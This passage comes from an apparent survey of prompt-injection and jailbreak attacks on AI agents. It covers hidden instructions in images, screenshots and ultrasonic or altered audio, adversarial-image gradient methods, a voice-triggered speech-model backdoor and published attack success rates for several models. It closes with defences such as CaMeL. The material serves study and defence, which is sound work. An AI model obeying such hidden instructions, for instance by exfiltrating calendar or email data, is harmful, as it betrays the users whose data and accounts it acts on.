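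Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, but their findings don't settle the question. They used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, and without knowing how many attempts failed, nobody can tell whether Copilot had become more resistant to such prompts. The team also has a commercial interest, since it developed a product to block these attacks after finding EchoLeak.

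Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility for such flaws to shift from vendors to users, because vendors would often be unable to fix them. With Copilot, Microsoft made all the repairs, and Ravia believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak. The parts a vendor can repair quickly are mostly the ordinary software around the model, and each new ability gives the vendor more to check. For example, Microsoft's documentation stated that the environment where Copilot runs programs blocks outgoing network traffic. Engineers can test that claim without prompting the model, and the ReLeak researchers found that it was false.

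## Instructions hidden in images and screenshots

Microsoft's classifier could process the EchoLeak email because it was text, but it failed to detect the attack. If an attacker puts the instruction in a picture, a filter that searches text finds nothing. Researchers demonstrated this on commercial products twice in 2025. The security firm Trail of Bits used a picture that looked different after software shrank it, and the browser company Brave used writing too faint for most people to notice.

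### A picture that changes when it shrinks

Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model to save computing power. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on this step. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which shrank it without showing a preview. An instruction became legible in the smaller copy, and Gemini followed it by emailing data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

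The researchers had connected Gemini to Zapier, a service that links different apps, and used Zapier's default configuration, which approved every tool request automatically. This setting let Gemini follow the instruction in the picture and send the data out without asking the user. If the program had asked for confirmation, the user might have noticed an unexpected request to send an email.

Scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers), and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model received.

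The simplest way to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel in every 16 and discard the rest. Whoever controls the kept pixels controls the whole smaller picture, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the discarded ones.

Better methods average neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. Bicubic scaling, for example, calculates each new pixel from a block of 16. In one common version, the four middle pixels have so much weight that brightening them by 40 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, brightens the new pixel by about 51, while the block's average brightness rises by only 10. Repeated across many blocks, this difference can form letters that are much clearer in the small picture than in the large one.

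An image made for one scaling method may not work with another, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits therefore first had to identify each product's method, so it submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and circles and examined how they were distorted. The attack depends much less on the model, because once the image is scaled down, the instruction is ordinary text that any model that can read text in images can read.

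The firm recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show users exactly what the model receives. It advises against searching for the least vulnerable scaling method. Other processing steps can also alter a picture. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, mentions dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

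A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, which is unlikely when an agent processes hundreds of pictures unattended. Trail of Bits considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Its account of the attacks includes no response from Google.

### Faint writing in a screenshot

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can answer questions about screenshots of web pages. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* how they had attacked the assistant through this feature. They placed instructions in an image on a web page, in faint light blue text on a yellow background. A user who took a screenshot would have had trouble seeing the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model with the user's question, without distinguishing the two. The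 injected text could then cause the assistant to misuse its browser tools.

Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, couldn't tell how Comet had read the words, because its code isn't public. They suspected optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of writing into characters. With OCR, the instruction would have existed as text before it reached the model, so Perplexity could have used other software to screen it or label it as untrusted. If the model read the picture directly, there was no such text to screen.

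Hidden instructions are dangerous because the assistant has the user's access to every site where they are logged in. Browsers normally prevent one website's code from reading another website's data, but an instruction on a public page could get the assistant to open the user's email or bank account.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and released the details on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no reply or fix. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said the company had worked directly with Brave to fix a different Comet flaw, which Brave had disclosed in August.

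Perplexity also had Comet audited before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page contained a forged user request that gave the assistant permission to share personal information. A second page relied on that permission to make the assistant collect the user's Gmail messages and send them to an attacker's address. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Brave still found a way to attack Comet through screenshots, much as the ReLeak team found new ways to extract data from Copilot after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

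Faint text keeps a person from noticing the attack, but it doesn't make a model more likely to follow the instructions. When Chaikin and Sahib tested another AI browser, Fellou, it showed some resistance to hidden instructions but still followed visible ones, even when the user had only asked it to open the page. An attacker has less need to hide the instructions when an agent browses alone.

The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work, since neither included a success rate. Brave also competes with Perplexity and was planning AI browsing features for its own 100 million users.

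### How a picture enters the prompt

If Comet did use OCR, it took an extra step that vision-language models don't need, because their encoders turn small squares of a picture, called patches, directly into vectors. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, has patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so it divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch starts out as 588 numbers.

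The encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes in information from surrounding patches, so that the parts of a letter or word can be interpreted together. A small network called a connector then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, so that they can be combined with the vectors from the typed prompt.

A model can respond to a sentence that appears only in an image because training on pictures and related text has taught it to associate certain shapes with certain meanings. It does not have to convert a picture of the word "approve" into the token "approve" first.

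A developer can add an OCR step so that an ordinary filter can check the words in a picture. But the OCR software has to read the same version of the picture as the model, because it might find nothing in the full-size picture from the Gemini demonstration. Even when they receive identical pixels, OCR software and an image encoder can differ in which text they detect. If the OCR software does recover the sentence, the filter still has to classify it as an attack.

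### Pictures that contain no writing at all

In both demonstrations, the model received text and read it correctly. An adversarial example instead has pixels altered so that the resulting vectors push the model towards a particular output. It contains no text for OCR to find or for a person to reveal by enlarging the image or adjusting its contrast.

The two kinds of attack also require different resources. Anyone can put writing in a picture, and the same picture may work on many products. To make an adversarial example, an attacker normally needs a private copy of the model, or of a very similar one, to calculate how each pixel should change. The scaling attack also requires a calculation, but it uses only the scaling formula and produces readable writing.

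Such calculations are easier with pixels than with words because pixels can change by small amounts. In the earlier example, a model assigns 98 percent probability to a token that begins a refusal and 2 percent to one that begins an answer. At temperature 1, the refusal token's score is higher by ln(98/2), or about 3.9. Suppose the user attaches a 224-by-224-pixel picture, which has 150,528 colour values, and that changing any one value by one level changes this gap by only 0.00001.

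With a copy of the network, an attacker can calculate for every value whether raising or lowering it narrows the gap. The list of these effects is called the gradient. If each value moves by *ε* levels in the helpful direction, the gap shrinks by approximately

*ε* × Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ|

where *g*ᵢ is the effect of changing value *i* by one level. For a change of three levels, this gives 3 × 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 4.5. The answer token is now 0.6 ahead, and its probability has risen from 2 to about 65 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by only about 0.01.

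The formula is accurate only for small changes, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Brightness comes in whole levels, so pictures are not strictly continuous, but the levels are close enough together for the method to work.

Text can't be changed in small steps, which helps explain why Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable for it. An attacker can calculate a useful direction in which to move a token's vector, but the new vector usually doesn't match any token, and the nearest real one may have a quite different effect. A short prompt also has perhaps twenty tokens to change, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

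### Optimised images rarely work on other models

An attacker has no copy of a closed commercial model such as Claude or Gemini, so they would have to make an adversarial image on an open model and hope that it transferred, meaning that it also worked on the closed one. There was reason to expect transfer, because adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers, and in 2023 researchers found that text strings optimised on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

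Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found very little transfer. They wanted one image that would make a model answer harmful requests of many kinds. For each attack they took a set of harmful prompts with matching harmful responses, and adjusted the pixels to minimise

*L*(image) = −Σ log *p*(response | prompt, image)

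where the sum runs over all the prompts and all the models under attack. *L* falls when the harmful responses become more probable. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated how harmful and helpful the answers were.

The researchers optimised images against 30 models one at a time, and the attack succeeded on every model within 500 steps, whether or not the model had safety training. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to optimise as an image for one model. But none of these images worked on models they had not been optimised against, even models that shared an encoder or a language model with a target.

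The researchers then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between near-identical models:

| Difference between attacked model and target | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, but the target had extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Target was the same model after three rounds of training instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
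| Same starting point, but the target's connector had been trained separately first | No transfer |
| Image optimised against eight models very similar to the target | Close to the maximum, except when the target's connector had been trained separately first |

The third result is surprising because both models were built from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why transfer fails. The order of training may change how the connector translates pictures into the language model's vectors, so that an image tuned to one translation is useless with another. The number of adjustable values may also matter, since an attacker who can adjust 150,528 of them can find solutions that depend on the peculiarities of a single model. But that can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers have just as many input values and attacks on them do transfer.

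This is good news for companies that rely on closed models, but it has limits. The study used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier and measured jailbreaks, whereas an attacker trying to hijack an agent may need it to take only one particular action. An earlier attempt to transfer images optimised for goals other than jailbreaks also failed, though it used only two models. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable images are impossible, and they mention other researchers who reported some.

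The last row of the table matters for products built on open models. A company that trains a public model a little further may end up with a model very similar to ones an attacker can download. If the company runs a public model unchanged, the attacker can develop the attack on that same model and doesn't need it to transfer.

Written instructions transfer between models much more readily, at least from resistant models to weaker ones, as Dziemian and colleagues showed by re-running attacks on other models. Readable instructions in a picture therefore seem a more immediate threat to a closed product than invisible changes to the picture's pixels.

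### Agents that work from screenshots

Readable instructions in images pose the greatest threat to agents that operate a computer by receiving screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes, which Anthropic calls computer use. Such an agent can't simply ignore text in images, because the buttons, menus and error messages it needs to read are also text in images.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, seemed to show that the model was especially vulnerable to prompt injection when it used a graphical interface. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. On a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. The last two percentages match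 successful attacks in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests also had 14 scenarios.

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect coding result probably exaggerates the contrast. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, failed in 7.03 percent of coding attempts. Either it was much easier to attack than Opus 4.6 or the coding test had become harder. The second explanation seems more likely to me, in which case weak attacks explain much of Opus 4.6's zero failure rate.

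By Opus 5, in July 2026, the difference between the two environments had almost disappeared. Attacks succeeded in 0.56 percent of coding attempts and 0.54 percent of computer-use attempts. The table gives the results for four models with extended thinking. For the browser test, it includes a column for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

| Model | Computer use, no safeguards: attempts | Scenarios | Browser, no safeguards: attempts | Scenarios | Browser, auto mode: scenarios |
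|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per model. The 0.54 percent for Opus 5 therefore represents about 15 successes, all in one scenario, where Shade succeeded 7.5 percent of the time. Because the sample is small, one vulnerable scenario out of 14 is compatible with up to about a third of similar tasks being vulnerable.

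The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic chose environments where the agent was certain to encounter the attack, which real agents often wouldn't, and ordinary code checked whether each attack had worked. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 across 11 environments, an average success rate of more than four in ten in those environments. Customers shouldn't encounter this exact configuration, because the product tested, Claude Cowork, always runs with at least some safeguards.

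Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in the computer use test, but in the browser test it failed about thirty times as often. A good result with one kind of screen is evidently a poor predictor of results with another.

The Decoder contrasted Opus 5's record of zero successful attacks in auto mode with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By the rule of three, a result of zero still allows for a small vulnerable share.

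The zero is a result for the whole system. Auto mode combines probes like those in the coding test with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Unlike the probes, the classifier doesn't have to find the instruction in the picture. Sending private files to an unknown address is equally suspicious whether the instruction came from an email or from faint blue writing. This could make the classifier especially useful against attacks through images, but Anthropic doesn't report how much each part contributed in the browser.

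It does report results with probes alone for coding and computer use. Probes prevented 70 percent of otherwise successful attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding but only 28 percent in computer use. The figures were 71 and 35 percent for Sonnet 5, and 68 and 54 percent for Opus 5. We would expect this pattern if planted instructions were harder to detect in screenshots. Mythos 5 is the exception, with 9 percent in coding and 44 percent in computer use, but its low attack rates make both figures uncertain.

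### How much of the risk comes from the pictures?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images. The coding and computer-use tests for Opus 5 involved different tasks, and Anthropic prepared the attacker, Shade, differently for each. Shade refined its coding attacks on older models before trying them on Opus 5, but optimised its computer-use attacks directly against the test scenarios. In the browser test, some attacks reached the agent in screenshots and others as text that it extracted from the page, but the published results combine the two.

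In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often against agents that worked from screenshots than against agents that used ordinary software tools, which is the opposite of the pattern in the Opus 4.6 results. Again, though, the two groups had different tasks.

A better test would give the same model the same task with the malicious sentence either typed or shown as a picture of the text, and make the same number of attempts with each version. If the attack succeeded equally often with both, the picture would matter only because it hides the attack from people and text filters. A higher success rate with the picture would suggest that safety training on text doesn't fully carry over to images. Testers could then shrink the picture or fade the writing until the model can no longer read it, and compare that point with the point at which people can't.

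Anthropic's descriptions of its computer-use and browser tests mention neither scaled pictures nor adversarial examples, so the zero in 129 scenarios is weak evidence about either. An outsider can't calculate gradients for Claude, and the poor transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found gives some reason to think that adversarial images made on open models would fail against it. A company whose agent runs on an open model lacks this protection, because an attacker can download the model and optimise a picture against it.

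## Attacks through speech and sound

A voice assistant's microphone picks up anyone in the room, whereas a picture reaches an agent only if someone uploads it or the agent opens a page. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Piggybacking on Perception*, using a Doubao phone, a smartphone with a built-in AI agent. While a user asked the assistant to check the weather and plan a route, the researchers played a second command on an ultrasonic signal. The assistant turned on location sharing and texted the link to the attacker's phone.

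### With and without a transcript

Older voice assistants handle a request in three steps. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, a language model generates an answer or a tool request from the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design is slow and loses everything in the sound except the words.

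Audio language models process sound without first transcribing it. An encoder converts the sound into vectors, or into tokens from a fixed audio vocabulary, and the language model processes them together with the developer's written instructions. Some of these models also generate speech directly and can process incoming audio while doing so.

Ordinary software can search a transcript for forbidden requests, show it to the user before the agent acts, and store it for investigators. A developer who uses an audio language model can run a separate speech recogniser to produce a transcript for these checks. But the recogniser and the model may interpret the same recording differently, as OCR software and an image encoder can disagree about a picture. If an attacker has added a sound optimised against the model to a harmless recording, the recogniser may transcribe only the harmless recording.

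Even an accurate transcript leaves out who was speaking. "Send my location to this number" is an ordinary request, so nothing in its wording would trigger a text filter, even if a stranger said it. A transcript also omits tone of voice. In the older design, the language model never receives the tone, which protects it from attacks that rely on tone. But testers who work from transcripts can't tell whether an audio model would answer the same words differently in another voice.

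The speech recogniser itself can also be compromised. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech models trained to add a bank-transfer order to the transcript whenever a particular person speaks. The researchers used two minutes of recordings of the actor Judi Dench to set this up. They passed the transcripts as user messages to four otherwise normal agents, all of which made harmful transfers. A filter on the transcript would find the order, but nothing in the text shows that the user never said it.

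### Inaudible commands and altered recordings

The ultrasonic attack on the Doubao phone reused a method from 2017. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploited a flaw in microphones, which are supposed to ignore sound above 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing. A microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound it receives, and also contains a small part proportional to the sound's square. Suppose an attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a recorded voice *m*(*t*), so that its strength at each moment is 1 + *m*(*t*). Squaring this signal produces very high frequencies, which the device filters out, and a slow part proportional to

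(1 + *m*(*t*))² / 2 = ½ + *m*(*t*) + ½ *m*(*t*)²

The middle term is the voice, and the last term adds some distortion. The microphone turns an inaudible signal into speech before any software receives it.

The attacker needed an ultrasonic speaker near the device but no access to its software. A portable version used a phone and less than $3 of extra parts. The method worked over the air on nearly all of 16 device models and with all seven speech recognition systems tested, including Siri and Alexa. The maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, depending on the device. Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode every time with office noise, but only 30 percent of the time with street noise.

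Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked the recogniser instead of the microphone. They used a full copy of DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla, to calculate small changes to a recording that would produce a transcript of their choice. They succeeded with all ten false transcripts they chose for each of 100 recordings. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the original, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech.

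None of these recordings still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Making them survive even MP3 compression required changes about 15 decibels louder, or more than five times the amplitude. Later in 2018, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reported altered recordings that worked every time from a loudspeaker and a radio, but that reliability again required larger changes. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the changes beneath louder sounds so that listeners couldn't notice them. They also made versions that survived room distortion, but only in simulation.

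### The same request in another voice

Jailbreaks can be audible, because the attacker is the user. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues took human recordings of 159 harmful requests and randomly varied their speed, pitch, volume and background sound, making up to 7,200 attempts per request. At least one attempt succeeded for 71 percent of the requests on both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's Realtime API, which powered ChatGPT's voice mode, and for 59 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the varied recordings had succeeded for three times as many requests as repeating the same recordings unchanged.

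*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares the same attack as text and as speech, a comparison Anthropic's tests did not make for text and images. On one set of harmful requests, a jailbreak based on fictional scenes succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 44 percent of the time as text and 58 percent as speech. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate rose only from 86 to 89 percent, and for Qwen2.5-Omni it fell from 99 to 85 percent. Speech is therefore not always more vulnerable than text, and an attack's success rate as text doesn't reliably predict its success rate as speech.

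*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 100 harmful requests spoken by a synthetic voice. In this table, a request counts as a successful jailbreak if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Form of the request | Attempts per request | Requests broken, average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 7.1% |
| Set in a story or role-play | 1 | 37.6% |
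| Altered recording (pitch, tempo, noise, echo) | 20 | 22.3% |
| Different voice (accent, emotion, age, gender, speed, language) | 20 | 45.8% |

The plain requests were tried only once, so some of the difference between 7.1 and 45.8 percent comes from the extra attempts. The two rows with 20 attempts are a fairer comparison, and in those, changing the voice worked about twice as often as changing the recording. However, some of the voice variants were in another language, which changes the words too.

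*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of tone by keeping the words the same. GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 15 of 95 cases (about 16 percent) when the delivery was designed to jailbreak it, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 percent for other changes that preserved the words. In a small test of human speech, three people each recorded 20 prompts. A panicked delivery succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings and a commanding one in 19. These 60 recordings share speakers and prompts, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would. Recordings played through the air worked less often, but the researchers lacked complete counts for that test.

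### A second voice in the recording

For agents, the more serious threat is that a third party's instructions can reach the model along with the user's. Liu and colleagues mixed hidden commands with users' speech in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, fast speech and foreign languages, and tested 11 models on the resulting audio in an environment with simulated tools.

| Model | Trials in which the agent followed the hidden command | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack |
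|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Flash-Lite's low attack success rate is not good evidence of security, because the model also failed to complete most ordinary requests. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the four models at following the user, and it also followed hidden commands most often. The researchers suggest that better perception makes a model more sensitive to faint or distorted speech. A language model helped judge the outcomes, so the rates may contain errors.

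The method of attack affected success even more than the model did. Ultrasonic commands succeeded in 82 percent of trials on average and whispered ones in 6 percent. But the researchers mixed these sounds digitally, while a real ultrasonic attack depends on the microphone, so the physical tests are more informative. On the Doubao phone, inaudible commands succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and most of the 20 volunteers, all from the researchers' own laboratory, noticed nothing unusual. In another test, from half a metre away, average success across all the attack methods fell from 69 percent with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28 percent with it at a right angle.

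An attacker can target an assistant remotely by tampering with a recording that the user later gives it. Chen and colleagues altered clips that a user might ask an assistant to summarise or identify, without knowing what the request would be. They optimised 15-second clips against 13 open models, disguised the changes as echo, and tested each clip with 100 new requests. On 12 of the models, the clips caused the behaviour the attacker wanted more than 90 percent of the time on average.

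SpeechGPT was the exception, with attacks succeeding 15 to 42 percent of the time depending on the attacker's goal. Its audio vocabulary has only 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for two similar models, which gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust the input. The small vocabulary presumably also discards detail that the model could use for legitimate requests.

The researchers then took clips that had worked on their own copies of the models and sent them to commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. The clips triggered an unauthorised tool call in 58 percent of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65 percent on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Clips made for Voxtral Mini also worked 41 percent of the time on Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such transfer for images, even between models that shared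 an encoder. Chen and colleagues caution that transfer between unrelated model families is still poor, and an attacker needs a copy of a related model.

Chen and colleagues mention videos as another possible way to deliver an altered soundtrack, though their experiments used only sound. A video can also carry instructions in its pictures, so checking the soundtrack alone would not be enough.

### Two thousand recordings of one sentence

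Voice models need more testing than text models because testers have to vary how a sentence sounds as well as its wording. Covering every combination of 10 accents, 5 tones of voice, 4 speeds and 10 kinds of background noise takes 2,000 recordings of one sentence. A test with 1,000 sentences would need two million recordings, before adding more speakers or different distances from the microphone.

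In tests by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, it took 75 seconds to prepare 20 voice variants of a request, run them and judge the answers. At that speed, 2,000 recordings would take about two hours per sentence for each model. Testers can save time by running many recordings at once or by choosing combinations at random, but a random sample that finds no successful attacks only tells them about voices and conditions like those sampled. Synthetic voices are easy to produce, but the researchers acknowledge that these voices may not represent natural accents, spontaneous speech or real microphones.

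Checks in a live conversation also have to be fast. An email filter can take several seconds without anyone noticing, but a pause that long would disrupt a conversation. Speed may be manageable, since the guard in the next table added only 0.14 seconds. Timing is a harder problem, because a guard can't judge a complete request until the speaker has finished, and by then a model that listens and speaks at the same time may already have begun to answer.

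### Defences and false alarms

The studies measured different attacks, so the rows of this table can't be ranked against one another.

| Defence | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceShield, a classifier that screens incoming sound | Requests broken by 20 different voices: 45.8% to 44.1% | Harmless requests refused: 17.1% to 30.7% |
| System prompt that urges caution | Requests broken by 20 different voices: 45.8% to 9.8% | Harmless requests refused: 17.1% to 46.1% |
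| Separating voices and comparing speakers | Hidden commands followed, average of ten methods: 49% to 14% | False alarms: up to 1.5% in traffic or a park, 14% in a cafeteria, 35% in a meeting |
| Monitoring the model's attention | Detected 93% of altered clips | Detected 69% after the attacker adapted |

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues tested the first two defenses. VoiceShield cut the success rate of jailbreaks spoken outright from 17.6 to 0.4 percent, but jailbreaks in a different voice succeeded almost as often as before. The cautious prompt worked much better against different voices but made the models refuse nearly half of all harmless requests.

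Liu and colleagues' defence separates overlapping sounds into tracks, checks whether they come from different speakers, and blocks the input if the second track contains meaningful speech. It needs no stored sample of the user's voice, but without one it can't tell an attacker from a colleague talking nearby. It may also fail if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, cases the researchers left for future work.

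Chen and colleagues found that altered clips draw an unusual share of the model's attention away from the user's request. Their detector relies on this shift, but an attacker who knew about it could make the shift smaller while reducing the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Simpler measures were less useful, and asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28 percent of the attacks.

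Ultrasonic commands can be detected because ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a detector called EarArray used this difference to identify 99 percent of inaudible commands. EarArray wouldn't help against a foreign-language command played at normal volume.

Little is known about how well deployed assistants resist these attacks. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues tested no commercial or real-time systems. Chen and colleagues sent files to commercial models but didn't test finished devices, and Liu and colleagues' study with volunteers used only one model of phone. None of the three studies measured how often attackers try this against real users, or how many attempts a company's own safeguards stop.

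Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask the user to confirm a suspicious command. In a meeting, their detector would trigger that question for about one in three harmless requests. A spoken "yes" would come through the same microphone that the attacker can reach. A tap on the screen would be safer, but it would remove much of the benefit of a voice assistant for a driver.

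## Restricting what the model can do: the CaMeL design

Filters and safety training work only when some model recognises or resists the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes a system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") that doesn't depend on this. The design assumes that untrusted text can fool any model that reads it, and uses ordinary code to limit the consequences.

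Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already suggested dividing an assistant into two models: one that plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the first model writes its plan as a program, and a third component tracks where every piece of data came from.

### Sending a report to Bob

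Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the budget report to Bob. His address is in the notes from Monday's meeting." The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which might look like this simplified plan, modelled on an example from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

```
notes   = read_file("monday-notes")
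address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("budget-report")
send_email(address, report)
```

The second line calls the reading model, which must return a value formatted as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results under names such as "address". The planning model never receives the notes or the address itself.

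The interpreter also gives each value a tag recording its sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values depends on their sources too, so the address carries the notes' tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and the tags and allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow a document to go only to people entitled to read it.

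If an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the reading model may try to follow it. The attack fails because that model has no tools and the program has no line that opens the inbox.

The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address and give their own. The reading model then returns the attacker's address in the expected format, and the program continues to its last line. The policy check there fails because the recipient isn't entitled to read the report. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

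A third version gives the address of a colleague who is entitled to read the report but shouldn't get it from this user. The policy allows the email, so the report goes to the wrong person.

The tags play a similar role to Hardy's capabilities. They link an action to its source, a link the recruitment system lacked, but they record only that the address came from the notes, not which sentence it came from.

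### What is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can influence which branch of an "if" the program takes, but it can't add a branch or a tool call. The policies add a second guarantee, about where data may go. Neither guarantee requires a model that resists injection or a proof about a neural network.

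Both guarantees rest on assumptions that can fail:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes in text from a web page, the planning model reads any instruction it contains as the user's own.
- The tags are correct, and the interpreter updates them properly at every step.
- Somebody has written policies that forbid the harmful actions.
- Agents don't pass untrusted text to one another as instructions.

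The second assumption does not fully hold in the published version. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the marker as depending on the balance. A later line can then send an email if the marker is still "rich", and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who controls only untrusted text can't add these lines, so the leak requires a plan that already has this structure.

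Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code that restarts a plan after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether a policy blocked it, so unlimited restarts can reveal the whole secret. They built an alternative whose information-flow rules come with machine-checked proofs. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the office-agent benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

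The fourth assumption fails when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message, including an instruction planted in the database, as its user's request, and its planning model added an email to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents in a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

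CaMeLoT extends the design by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require that no plan disconnect a computer from the network without approval. Software converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks the rule, the software sends that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. Verification is practical because a plan is a short program with only a few kinds of step. However, the software simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

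### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and the cost

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the original test, which used OpenAI's o3 model. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84 percent without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompting defences.

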